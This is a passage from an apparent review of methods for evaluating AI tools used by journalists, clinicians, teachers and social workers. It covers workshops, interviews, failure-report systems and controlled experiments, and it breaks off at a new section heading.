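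Before the workshop, participants rated from one to seven how important it was to benchmark various tasks and values. The organisers used these ratings and earlier research to choose six uses: extracting information from documents, semantic search (searching by meaning, not exact words), summarising, turning a story into another format such as a quiz, background research, and fact-checking. They also chose six values: accuracy, transparency, confidence or uncertainty, accountability, objectivity and timeliness. They left the values loosely defined to see how practitioners would interpret them.

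After an introduction to benchmarks, each participant joined two 90-minute sessions in groups of three or four. A trained researcher moderated each group and took notes. Groups working on a use of AI first discussed how they used it or would use it. They then discussed what a high-quality result contains and who gets to decide, devised a test case with good and bad outputs, and considered where the data could come from. Groups working on a value first discussed its place in their own work, then imagined how an AI system might violate it. Participants wrote notes on their own before discussing each question.

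Many participants found it hard to turn their professional instinct into a measurement that would work across journalism. They were used to judging a model by trying it on the story in front of them, an approach some called "vibe-based". When they tried to write down criteria, these changed with the situation. For example, a summary for readers should be engaging and the right length, while one for a reporter's own research needs to be unbiased and show where each point came from. A benchmark that used one rubric for both would give misleading scores for at least one of them.

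Search caused a similar problem, which two standard measures make clear:

precision = relevant documents returned ÷ all documents returned

recall = relevant documents returned ÷ all relevant documents in the archive.

Suppose an archive holds 20 relevant documents. Tool A returns ten documents, nine of them relevant, so its precision is 90 percent and its recall 45 percent. Tool B returns 60, of which 18 are relevant, so its precision is 30 percent and its recall 90 percent. A reporter checking one date would prefer A. An investigative reporter who must avoid missing documents would accept B's irrelevant results. A benchmark that averaged the two measures would rank A higher for both reporters. Participants in the search group recognized this problem and suggested separate benchmarks that weight precision and recall differently for different tasks.

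The values also conflicted. Publishing quickly leaves less time for checking, which threatens accuracy and accountability. Participants worried that disclosing AI use could hurt the business, and that a newsroom careful about uncertainty would lose readers to competitors making bolder statements. Some thought certain values couldn't apply to a model at all. According to one group's notes, "We can't hold AI systems accountable," because their outputs are hard to reproduce.

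The groups also could not agree on whose judgement should count as ground truth. Depending on the task, it might be the audience's, the editors' or the legal department's, and style varies between newsrooms. This differs from the disagreement among radiologists at Urbanside about where a tumour ended, because two editors can agree on every fact in a summary and still want different summaries.

By the end of the day, participants were divided over what to build. Some wanted a standard benchmark for the whole industry, to help newsrooms decide whether to adopt a new model and to put pressure on developers. Many preferred a guide that each newsroom could adapt to its own work, and Li and colleagues built a prototype of it.

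### From whiteboard to cookbook

The "cookbook" consists of three computational notebooks, documents that combine explanations with code the reader can run. Each uses the data behind a published investigation. The investigations covered banned goods on Amazon, reports of unwanted sexual behaviour on six apps, and how US federal agencies use AI in handling freedom of information requests. Journalists had already labelled the data for their stories, so their labels could serve as ground truth.

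A notebook starts with the reporting task and describes the data, including gaps and possible human errors. It then supplies a prompt, a list of models and an estimate of what the run will cost. It explains how it turns a value into a score and shows the models' results side by side. A journalist with little technical skill can change the prompt or the models without breaking the rest, and a more expert one can put in the newsroom's own documents.

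The best example of a value becoming a test is how the notebook handles uncertainty. Reporters had marked some entries in one dataset "unsure", and the notebook compares the models' answers with the reporters' on those entries. A confident answer there would go beyond what the reporters had been able to establish. Someone calculating an ordinary accuracy score might drop such entries as unusable.

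The cookbook lacks much of what participants had asked for, mainly because the researchers couldn't get the data. Several organisations were willing to share internal material for research, including for a test of summaries, but none would release it for a public benchmark. Participants feared that technology companies would train models on anything published, which would also spoil the test. Most of the public datasets the researchers found lacked reporters' annotations or an account of the method. Data journalists sometimes publish both, so all three notebooks are about extracting information. Reporters rarely show such output directly to readers, so the notebooks can't test the difference between internal and public use that participants had stressed. The notebooks also score each value separately and give no help when two values conflict. Li and colleagues offer the cookbook as a prototype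 and have yet to show that newsrooms use it or make better decisions with it.

### Opening with a framework or with questions

The journalism organisers chose the topics in advance but left the definitions open. Some other organisers have fixed more in advance and some have left more open, and both groups have missed things.

Reinmund and colleagues started with a complete framework. Their eleven cards name problems that earlier research had found in health and social care, such as inconsistent data, disrupted workflows and additional labour, and each card has a real example and some questions on the back. Ten people from an English adult social services department and 16 from a network of GP practices used the cards to examine their own prediction and classification tools, none of which involved generative AI. A director who had attended workshops that began with a blank sheet of paper called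 the ready-made problems "super helpful". Some participants had never considered poor environmental conditions, which would include the badly lit rooms in the Thai eye clinics.

Ready-made solutions were less popular. At the social services department, participants chose countermeasures from a list, and the same director said this "stifled any kind of wider creative thinking". The researchers have since changed the exercise so that people sketch eight ideas in eight minutes before they see the list, but have not yet tried this version in a workshop. Listing problems seems to help people recognise what is happening in their own organisation, but a list of remedies can't take account of its budget, staff and software, which the participants know better than the researchers do.

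In Geneva, Bjelogrlic and colleagues began with open questions and no technical introduction. They planned six one-hour workshops, short enough for a hospital lunch break, and used the results of each to prepare the next. For the second, they listed possible transparency measures drawn from a Swiss government standard, the EU's AI Act and a Stanford index that rates AI developers on transparency. Participants sorted these by importance. Human review of automated decisions ranked highest, with 84 percent calling it essential, compared with 4 percent for information on environmental impact.

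However, the list, drawn from three respected frameworks, left out data confidentiality and patients' consent. The organisers noticed only because participants kept raising these concerns in discussion, and added both to the final workshop. There, confidentiality became a top priority in the scenarios in which AI was more deeply involved in care.

The American teachers, who wrote their criteria without a list, made the opposite omission and mentioned privacy only once. Their most common concerns were whether a tool was trustworthy and open about its sources (27 of 55 teachers), accurate (26) and usable by all pupils (26). Demszky and colleagues suggest that the teachers assumed their school districts had dealt with privacy. That is plausible, but giving them a card labelled "privacy" would have quickly settled the question. Some teachers also found the task too open and wanted more guidance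 and more time.

None of these teams ran the same workshop both with and without a framework, so the comparison is only suggestive. It favours asking open questions first, showing the list afterwards, and then following up any concern that appears only in the answers or only on the list. If the list comes first, organisers can't easily tell whether participants would have raised a concern unprompted.

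Open questions also influence which problems participants raise. The Geneva organisers asked about transparency, and 25 of 29 participants rated it important or very important, although 13 had never come across the idea in connection with AI. Participants were less likely to bring up a problem that had little to do with transparency, such as a slow internet connection.

The later Geneva workshops show the benefit of holding a series rather than a single day. Participants rated how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in five situations, then rated the situations again after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what methods for explaining AI can and can't do. The average requirement after the briefing ranged from 6.5 out of 10 for a public information chatbot to 7.7 for treatment recommendations. The briefing changed the averages by no more than 0.25 points, far less than participants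 differed from one another. Lawyers then answered the group's questions about liability and consent, and in the last workshop participants judged concrete solutions. Of the 151 evaluated, they accepted 79 as they stood and rejected two, including a proposal to record AI's involvement in the patient's care plan. A hospital that had stopped after the second workshop would have known that people wanted transparency, but could have built a feature that they would later have rejected.

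### Imagined failures and live tasks

The Geneva participants wanted a human to review automated decisions but didn't have to do it themselves. Faas and colleagues had their 12 participants try it first. All had graded students' work before, in computer science or psychology, and they worked in groups of three. Each received 82 answers that an AI system had already graded and had 20 minutes to check them, or just under 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to oversee the system.

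In all four groups, people started grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one complained. Another knew that the job was to oversee the AI, but fell back into old grading habits because of how the answers were laid out. They didn't think of checking just a selection until afterwards, such as answers with full or zero points, where they expected the AI to do worse, or students for whom a small error would mean failing.

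Discussion alone would probably not have produced this finding. If asked beforehand how they would oversee an AI system, these graders would probably have said they would check its grades, without noticing that this could mean doing the whole job again. The experience also changed their designs. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade, and all four added ways to sort or group the answers so that a person could focus on the important ones.

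Still, what people ask for after a live task may not improve their performance. One group wanted a penguin on the screen that danced when a student had written a good answer, and another wanted a chatbot with a human name. Faas and colleagues take the wish for company seriously, because bored overseers stop paying attention, but they warn that such features might affect oversight. The study recorded participants' experiences and ideas but did not count the wrong grades they missed. It also covered only a 20-minute first encounter, and a workshop cannot reproduce the weeks that the Kenyan clinicians at Penda had in which to start ignoring alerts.

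Showing people real outputs takes less effort than running a full task. In Hawaiʻi, it helped teachers notice things they might not have thought to list. An AI-generated picture of a modern Hawaiian classroom looked to them like one from the 1980s, and all the children in it seemed to be Polynesian, although many of their own pupils were white. Zhao and colleagues grouped the teachers' examples into five kinds of misrepresentation: false information, superficial local colour, Western versions of history, too little diversity, and the treatment of Hawaiian culture as something from the past. Some examples came from the teachers' own work. One teacher had asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year, and it had confused two stories about Māui.

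The teachers' ideas for auditing tools also showed that ordinary fact-checking can fail for a traditional story or proverb, which can have several legitimate versions, so there may be no single correct text to compare an output with. Teachers in the fourth workshop wanted to know who had written a source and who that person's teacher had been, because this is how they decide whether to trust it. The researchers had planned to design a general auditing tool for Hawaiʻi's teachers but gave up the idea after hearing this. A benchmark developer might have marked a legitimate version wrong because it differed from the one in the answer key.

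Trying out a tool can also narrow people's expectations. The maths teachers spent part of their first day using ChatGPT, and only six of their 211 criteria described an AI that would improve their teaching, for instance by objecting to a bad idea. Nearly all the others were criteria for an assistant that carries out the teacher's plans. Teachers may not want coaching from software, but their criteria may also reflect the product they had just used, which mostly does what people tell it to do.

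### What people will say, and in front of whom

One objection to workshops is that they reveal only what people can put into words and are willing to say in front of others. The clerk at the Canadian hospital who told researchers about a surgeon's misleading procedure codes might well have kept quiet with that surgeon and a manager in the room, and the surgeon had little reason to mention the codes.

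Live use of a system answers the first half of this objection well. The graders hadn't known how strong their old habits were until they saw themselves following them. But a task reveals only the skills it requires, so checking grades in a seminar room wouldn't show how a tutor deals with a student who comes to complain.

Separate groups might help with the second half, if staff can talk without their managers. The evidence is thin, because these teams separated people for other reasons or not at all. Faas and colleagues divided computer scientists from psychologists to get a wider range of ideas, and the maths teachers tried ChatGPT with people in similar roles. The Geneva organisers deliberately mixed clinicians, patients, students and technical staff, because a solution had to be both feasible and acceptable to patients.

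Mixed groups can produce criticism too. At the network of GP practices, staff responsible for introducing the tool were surprised to hear how little confidence some clinical users had in it. One had never sat down with a clinical team that was using it. The clinicians might have said more in a separate session, but the people who could act on their criticism would have had to read about it later. Reinmund and colleagues interviewed only two people from that site afterwards, neither of them a frontline health professional, so nobody knows what, if anything, the clinicians held back. The session also ran out of time before anyone could plan a response, and one participant said that discussing problems without that step "just kind of got everyone riled up".

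The journalism organisers took notes instead of recording so that participants could speak without worrying about their employers' disclosure rules. This probably made people more willing to describe internal tools and failed experiments. However, it protects participants only from people outside the room, so it doesn't help a reporter whose editor is in the same group. Photographs preserve the participants' own sticky notes, but the record of what people said aloud depends on what the researchers thought worth writing down, and nobody can check the exact words. In Saarland, Faas and colleagues filmed their sessions, so they could study gestures and emphasis as well as speech.

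Private writing offers more protection. The Geneva participants filled in questionnaires under code numbers before and after the workshops, which let them raise things they preferred not to discuss. None of the six teams tested whether people disclose different failures in private than in a group. When the failure is a colleague's habit, as with the surgeon's procedure codes, a confidential interview or an anonymous report is probably better than a workshop, however the participants are seated.

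## Interviews, surveys and failure reports from workers

Confidential interviews and written reports can also cover incidents too rare for a fieldworker to count on seeing, and situations where an observer would be unwelcome, such as a social worker's visit to a family in crisis. But they reveal only the failures that someone noticed, remembers and is willing to describe.

### AI-written records in British social work

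In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how AI affects society, published *Scribe and prejudice?*, which is about tools that record a social worker's conversations and turn them into transcripts, summaries or official documents. The project's plan, *Transcribing trust*, asked how social workers were using these tools and how councils judged whether they worked. Interviews for the project ran from spring to autumn 2025 and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation.

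Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, presented the results in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Most of the 39 interviews were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with senior managers and with experts from industry and universities.

Most of the social workers saved time, though the amount ranged from an occasional two or three minutes to half the time they spent on documents. Some were working normal hours for the first time in years. Many also felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes.

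Even the most enthusiastic social workers had come across errors. In the most serious example, a tool recorded signs of suicidal thoughts that the person had never mentioned. The social worker said this could have had consequences later "if I hadn't checked that and it had gone into the case note". Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes this interview and another about a child's file that contained wrong names and talk about a cat. One social worker described the language a tool used about children in her care as "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

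A tester could catch the invented suicidal thoughts by comparing the summary with the recording. The language about children is harder to test for, because someone first has to know how the profession thinks a child's record should be written. Both kinds of error matter long after the visit, because courts use these records as evidence and people who grew up in care ask to read them.

Councils expected social workers to catch the errors, but hardly anyone had defined what a proper check involves. Some interviewees went through each document line by line and saved no time. Others skimmed it for about two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. Nobody reported errors in their own finished records, but people had seen them in colleagues' records. Those colleagues would presumably also have reported no errors of their own, so at least some of this confidence must be misplaced.

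The check also matters to the public. At the same webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read one of three versions of a care assessment. The social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Carers rated the third version much lower on nearly every measure. They rated the checked version as more transparent than the handwritten one but less private. Their support therefore depends on a check that some social workers complete in two minutes.

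The councils' own evaluations mostly measured efficiency. One manager wanted to test whether staff could make two home visits a day instead of one. A social worker recalled that the team mostly discussed uses and time saved "rather than a quality aspect". Bruff explained that councils often buy the tools because they are short of staff and money, so they need to show a saving. A few councils with more resources ran thorough evaluations that included people with experience of care.

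Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, gave the webinar a much more favourable account. He said that his council's pilot had saved staff up to nine hours a week on average, and that records had become more detailed and accurate. He requires staff to edit every note. But he did not say how errors compared before and after staff began using the tool, and his planned follow-up would again measure how staff spend their time. His council had trained 1,100 people and had 300 regular users, so a study of regular users would also leave out many trained staff who decided against the tool or seldom used it.

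Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, concedes in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the report, that carefully used tools may produce records as good as a busy social worker's own notes, or better. That is a fair point, because people also forget things and mishear names. Settling it would require counting errors in both kinds of record, and councils don't have detailed comparisons of accuracy even between AI tools.

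The interviews are still good evidence that these errors happen, and an earlier study supports them. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes an Alan Turing Institute evaluation of Magic Notes, a tool used by 85 British councils. The evaluation drew on usage and feedback from 91 staff in three English councils in 2024. Staff also reported inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions that sometimes took a long time to correct.

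### A larger survey and a closer look at responsibility

Interviews with 39 people can't show how widely a profession uses AI. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,179 US social workers between October 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 63.5 percent had used AI in their current job. The most common uses were writing letters and reports (32.5 percent) and clinical documentation (29.1 percent). Many respondents felt they had too little training, and they often raised concerns about privacy, bias and relying too much on automated decisions.

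The survey also found use of general-purpose AI tools, which the British study mostly didn't cover. Almost 45 percent of respondents used ChatGPT or another OpenAI product, while about 12 percent used AI products made for human services. A council that has bought a note-taking tool can at least ask the supplier for its records, but an employer may not know that a social worker drafted a paragraph in a personal chatbot account.

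The researchers recruited volunteers through the National Association of Social Workers and two government departments, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. Use also varied by type of work, from about 60 percent in mental health to 85 percent in policy, so a different mix of jobs would give a different average. These percentages are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often AI makes errors. Every respondent could have seen an error whether one note in ten was faulty or one in ten thousand.

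Longer interviews can show why workers find a failure hard to deal with. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States for about 90 minutes each. The interviewer met them at their workplaces and had them demonstrate their systems, but did not observe their ordinary work. Six were doctors whose software flagged possible problems or suggested diagnoses, which they could reject. Five worked in banking, where software approved or refused loans. The other five used systems that assigned tasks or made recommendations their employers expected them to follow.

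The bankers had to explain decisions they had not made and often could not understand. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. Another had served two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only apologise. Bank managers also described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, and said the software gave them little chance to add that context.

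Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers answer for decisions they no longer control. It could persist even if the software predicted defaults perfectly. A bank that tested only the software's predictions would miss that its staff couldn't tell a customer what to change before applying again.

But each arrangement appeared in only one sector, so the study can't separate the effect of imposed decisions from other differences between hospitals, banks and restaurants. Interviewees also disagreed about what counted as a failure. A restaurant worker said that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after an inspection and then went back to their own arrangements. A supply chain analyst complained that ignoring such a system "breaks everything for everyone else". Either could be right about their own workplace, but checking would require observing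 the work.

### Reports with the conversation attached

An interviewee may remember a bad answer but not the wording of the request that produced it, so failure-reporting systems try to collect the details soon after the event. Cabrera and colleagues introduced an early example, Deblinder, in 2021. Users described in their own words how or why a model had failed, and developers grouped similar descriptions into possible patterns. Because ten complaints about the same thing could be a coincidence, the developers then collected more examples to check whether the model was worse at those cases.

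A single wrong answer from a chatbot may be only part of a long exchange. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension with a short form for reporting conversations with ChatGPT. Users describe the conversation, its purpose and how it went. They also add a link to it and rate their satisfaction from one to five. The system then retrieves the full conversation and stores it with the user's report. Users can delete their reports at any time.

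In a two-week trial, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could retrieve the conversations for 194 of them. The students gave an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, but their comments or ratings showed that 45 of the 194 conversations (about 23 percent) had not met their goals. One student gave a rating of 4 after 16 follow-up messages and wrote that the answers were wrong about 10 percent of the time, but the researchers found no sign of a problem in the conversation itself.

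People reported failures in 30 percent of conversations with follow-up messages and 12 percent of those with a single exchange. Ojewale and colleagues interpret long conversations as a sign of difficulty, not engagement. This is partly right, but length alone would be a poor way to detect failures, because 70 percent of the conversations with follow-ups had no reported failure. People also send more messages because the first answer was bad, or because a task such as fixing code normally takes several attempts.

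The failure rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because the researchers asked students to report conversations that seemed worth reflecting on. If 10 percent of all conversations failed, and students reported 30 percent of their failures but only 10 percent of their successes, failures would make up 25 percent of the reports. If students were more likely to report successes, the true failure rate could be well above the reported one. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations, with users' permission, which would show how much students' choices about what to report affect the rate.

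Using this design in a clinic or social work office would be harder. The researchers told students not to submit private conversations, which would rule out much of what nurses and social workers most need to report. An employer would need to keep the conversations inside its own systems, and workers might then worry about who could read them. The researchers also wrote the form themselves, although the system lets other groups change its questions. They recommend that future users help decide what counts as failure before data collection begins.

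Some councils already collect feedback on their note-taking tools. Kingston Council in London receives a weekly digest of comments on Magic Notes and works with the supplier, Beam, to adjust the templates, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. Staff can therefore get a recurring fault fixed without waiting for a study. The digest also helps the council identify where more training or engagement might increase use. But a council that wants higher use may see a worker's reluctance as a training problem when the worker has found a fault in the tool.

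### From a case report to a corrective action

Serious failures need more investigation than a comment form allows. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they reconstruct a death or complication and ask what should change, without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar reviews for harm and near misses involving AI used by hospital staff.

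One of their examples illustrates their five-step process. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis is new to a clinic and asks for more methotrexate. Her old records give the dose but not how often she takes it, and the label on her bottle lists it as a daily medicine. Patients with her condition normally take it weekly, and a daily dose can be fatal. The AI recommends refilling the daily prescription.

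First, a clinician, a review of records or routine monitoring detects a failure. At intake, the person reporting the case records the tool, the request, the answer, what a safe answer would have been and what harm could have followed. The hospital then preserves evidence such as the model version, what the clinician saw on screen and any logs. If some of this evidence is missing, reviewers go ahead and record the gap as a weakness to fix. Frontline staff have to start the process, but investigators do the technical work.

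In the fourth step, a group that includes clinicians, safety staff and computing specialists classifies the case by its trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action. Here the trigger is the incomplete record and the wrong label. The mechanism is that the AI used the label without checking it, and the effect is a dangerous recommendation. Corrective actions could include a pharmacist's review of risky refills and an automatic check on how often a patient takes methotrexate. The last step is to assign each action to someone, with a deadline, and to follow it up.

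This separation is useful because the same wrong answer can need different fixes. If the clinician never saw a warning, retraining the model would not help. Mui and colleagues want reviewers to trace where the risk entered and how it spread, rather than blame either the AI or the clinician for the whole event. Mui and colleagues also say the group should be independent of the AI's developers and suppliers and have the authority to assign actions across the hospital.

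So far this is only a proposal, and the evidence for it is thin. Mui and colleagues created all five example cases by prompting Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, but they appear from their initials to be two of the paper's authors, who would be expected to understand their own categories. Each case is also a wrong answer to a single request, which an ordinary benchmark of drug questions could have caught.

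The infant's death at Penda Health, where nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the AI's alerts, would be a much better test of the method. A review would have to record that this evidence was missing, make someone responsible for tracking whether alerts were acknowledged, and check later that the tracking had been done. In a proper test, reviewers who did not help design the method would try it on such cases in several hospitals, then check whether the same failures became less common.

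### When employers discount what workers know

A reporting system is of little use if managers think the workers don't understand the technology. Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* that this view is especially common in social work, home care and school teaching. Women do most of this work in the United States, and it has relatively low pay and status. The researchers reviewed studies of AI in all three occupations and identified six failure modes that reinforce one another.

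| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Others misunderstand the workers' expertise | Health officials and executives praised home care aides, then belittled their skills |
| Managers' goals come before workers' needs | Most home care technology serves agencies, patients or higher-status staff |
| Designers exclude the workers | Developers asked child welfare staff for their views only after building a model |
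| Evaluations favour the AI | Managers compared staff with the model on the outcome it was built to predict |
| Workers can't refuse the tool | Child welfare staff feared for their jobs if they disagreed with it "too often" |
| Workers get the blame | Commentators called teachers old-fashioned or incompetent when classroom technology went unused |

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff in a US county decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate, is a clear example of a poorly evaluated tool. It scores each family's risk from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. But the staff's training and the law require them to consider immediate danger. Suppose a child is in danger tonight, an investigator arranges for a relative to move in, and the family stays together. Investigating was the right decision, but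 an evaluation based on removals would count it as a false alarm.

When staff used a form to question a score, they often got an explanation of why it was right. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one told researchers. The failures reinforce each other when managers misunderstand the job, choose a measure that makes workers look worse than the model, and then treat the workers' objections as further evidence that they don't understand the model.

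Kawakami and colleagues support their claim about status by comparing these workers with judges and doctors. Judges could ignore a similar risk tool without fearing for their jobs. Doctors ignored so many early decision aids that developers had a reason to find out what doctors needed. In contrast, a 2022 review found only nine studies of technology to support home care aides, and none had evaluated the technology's long-term effects on the aides.

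The cases make the argument plausible but can't establish that low status causes poor evaluation. The researchers chose these occupations because they had already done research with workers in each, and they didn't select comparable cases from high-status jobs in the same way. Radiologists have high status, but they also got a poor test, because the developers of Urbanside's mammogram tool withheld patients' earlier images from them. Tight budgets and the difficulty of measuring good care could also explain some of the pattern.

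The British interviews only partly fit the theory. Consistent with the theory, councils judged the tools mainly by efficiency and made social workers responsible for errors. But most of the social workers wanted to spend less time on paperwork, so they shared the managers' goal. Many could decide when to use the tools, and Parker writes that they saw the tools as supporting their professional skills.

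AI note-taking is a good way to test the claim because doctors and social workers use similar tools. Researchers could collect evaluations from both professions and remove the job titles. Independent raters would then judge whether workers had helped choose the criteria and whether anyone had measured the quality of the notes. The comparison would have to allow for differences in budgets and regulation, since British rules treat these tools as medical devices in health care. If social work evaluations were no worse after these adjustments, the claim about status would be much weaker.

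Testing the loop would take longer, because researchers would need to measure managers' opinions of their staff before a tool arrived and again after it had failed. If those opinions didn't fall, the failures might share a cause without reinforcing one another. An experiment could also randomly assign some councils to let social workers choose the evaluation criteria, then compare how many known errors each evaluation found.

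### Errors that never reach a report

The number of reports depends on much more than the number of failures:

reports = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share of noticed failures reported.

Suppose two councils each produce 10,000 AI-written notes a year. In the first, 2 percent of notes contain a serious error, and staff notice half of these errors and report one in five of those they notice. The council receives 20 reports about 200 errors. In the second, 1 percent contain a serious error, and staff notice 80 percent and report half of those, so the council receives 40 reports about 100 errors. Judged by reports alone, the second council would look twice as bad, although it has half as many errors. Reports may also rise after a council trains people to spot errors, and fall when staff become too busy to check.

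Some errors are almost impossible for one person to notice. A social worker might spot an invented sentence but not notice that a remark from an hour-long conversation is missing. Parker gives the example of a slight gender bias in summaries, where each summary may seem reasonable and the bias would show only if someone compared many of them. Mui and colleagues expect hospital staff to report more near misses when they recognise that AI was involved, so problems with AI built invisibly into other software may go unreported.

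Making a tool more efficient can also reduce the number of errors that workers report. If software had sent the Care Fish notes straight to the record, the social workers would probably have reported fewer errors even if the notes were no better.

Workers may also have good reasons not to report failures. Someone who reports an invented statement in a filed record admits to having approved it. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for a tool's inaccuracies, and the child welfare staff who feared disagreeing with a score had little reason to document every objection. Anonymous reports reduce the risk, but investigators can't ask the person who reported the failure what happened next. Mui and colleagues recommend blameless reviews, which in the United States may qualify for legal protection if hospitals hold them within a recognised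 patient safety system. Staff still have to trust managers to follow the rules.

A council could estimate the error rate more directly by comparing a random sample of notes with the original recordings. This doesn't depend on a busy social worker noticing or admitting errors. The sample has to be large enough, though, because even if checkers found no serious errors in 200 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, or 150 notes out of 10,000. Checkers can use workers' reports to decide what to look for, such as invented risks or demeaning language.

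Workers also described problems to the institute that an audit of recordings would miss. Some children were uncomfortable with a recorder because it reminded them of police interviews. If such a child says less, the AI may summarise the conversation perfectly, and only the child or a social worker who knows them well could report that something was missing.

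## Controlled experiments with professionals using AI

A social worker who notices that a child says little while a recorder is running can't be sure the recorder is the reason, because the child may also be tired or dislike the questions. In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign professionals to work with or without the AI, so tired children, difficult cases and skilled workers should be spread roughly equally between the two groups. If the groups are large and their results differ, the AI is the most likely cause, and the size of the difference is an estimate of its effect.

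The professionals in these experiments are subjects, however, and researchers choose the task and the measure of success before anyone starts. Changing either partway through would spoil the comparison. A nurse who thinks the researchers are measuring the wrong thing can only carry on or drop out, whereas the Örebro railway workers were able to turn an inquiry about timings into one about the loss of skill.

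### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Since 2020, engineers at Ohio State University have been developing a method called Joint Activity Testing. They test people and an AI tool together on cases where the tool does well, badly or somewhere in between, and look at the results for each kind of case separately. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods reported a large experiment of this type in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025.

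Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, the software added nothing, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations pointing out relevant data, or both. Good performance meant being more concerned about the patients heading for an emergency than about the others.

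In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Performance can fall by more than 100 percent because the researchers measured how well participants told emergencies apart from other patients. For example, if nurses without AI rate emergencies four points higher than other patients, a 60 percent improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points, a 100 percent fall closes it, and a 120 percent fall leaves emergencies rated 0.8 points lower than other patients.

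An average hides this. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the AI misleads, and take 60 percent as the gain when it is right and 110 percent as the loss when it misleads. The average change is then

(1 − *q*) × 60% − *q* × 110%.

With *q* at 5 percent, the average improvement is about 51 percent, and the average stays positive until the AI misleads in more than a third of cases. This calculation is simplified, because the published figures are for the best and worst predictions and most would fall in between. But a hospital could easily buy the tool because of that average while its nurses missed emergencies they would have caught without it.

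Surprisingly, the nurses followed the algorithm even in some cases that it handled poorly and they handled easily on their own. Designers often hope that showing the evidence behind a prediction will help people catch mistakes, but adding annotations made no significant difference, even when the data contradicted the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". None of the four conditions changed the bar itself, so its prominence may explain some of the effect.

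Most participants were students reading old cases on a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward can look at the patient or ask a colleague who has been there all night. The researchers allowed for differences in clinical experience and argue that experience doesn't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to settle that. They also chose the cases to cover good and bad AI performance, so their figures measure the damage from a misleading prediction but not how often one would appear on a real ward. A hospital would have to count that from its own records.

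AI Frontiers also reports that every technology the group has tested this way had significant vulnerabilities. The group looks for hard cases, so this is expected, and it doesn't mean that every such tool does more harm than good. The researchers accept that the method takes expertise and is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone.

### The public and a knowledgeable chatbot

The nurses received a prediction without having to ask for it. Chatbot users have to ask and also supply the facts, and an experiment led by Andrew Bean at Oxford shows how much can go wrong when they do. The participants were nearly 1,300 members of the public, not professionals. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the task. Doctors wrote detailed medical scenarios, and participants had to say what the condition might be and what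 to do next, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some used a language model, while the control group used whatever they liked, which for most people was a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models alone identified the condition 95 percent of the time and recommended the right action a little over 56 percent of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35 percent of the time and the right action about 44 percent of the time. People using search tools identified the condition more than 40 percent of the time.

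The fall from 95 percent for the model alone to 35 percent for people using it shows that the problem lay in the exchange between person and model, since the model had the medical knowledge. The comparison with search shows whether the chatbot was worth using at all, and for naming the condition it was worse than what people would have done anyway. A benchmark tests only the model, so it would have produced the 95 percent figure but neither comparison.

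The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong (Nature Asia, 2026). Participants often left out facts or got them wrong, the models sometimes gave misleading answers, and some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and received advice from GPT-4o to seek help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache" and got a reply from the same model suggesting a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

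A triage nurse would know that a sudden onset matters and would mention it, so these figures shouldn't be applied to professionals. Nurses might still have trouble judging the advice that comes back, as the Ohio State participants did. The Oxford participants were also working from a written description and didn't have the headache themselves. The researchers ran the study in late 2024, with the models of the time. A current model may well ask how quickly the pain came on, which would remove that failure, so the size of the gap needs measuring again.

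### Developers who felt faster than they were

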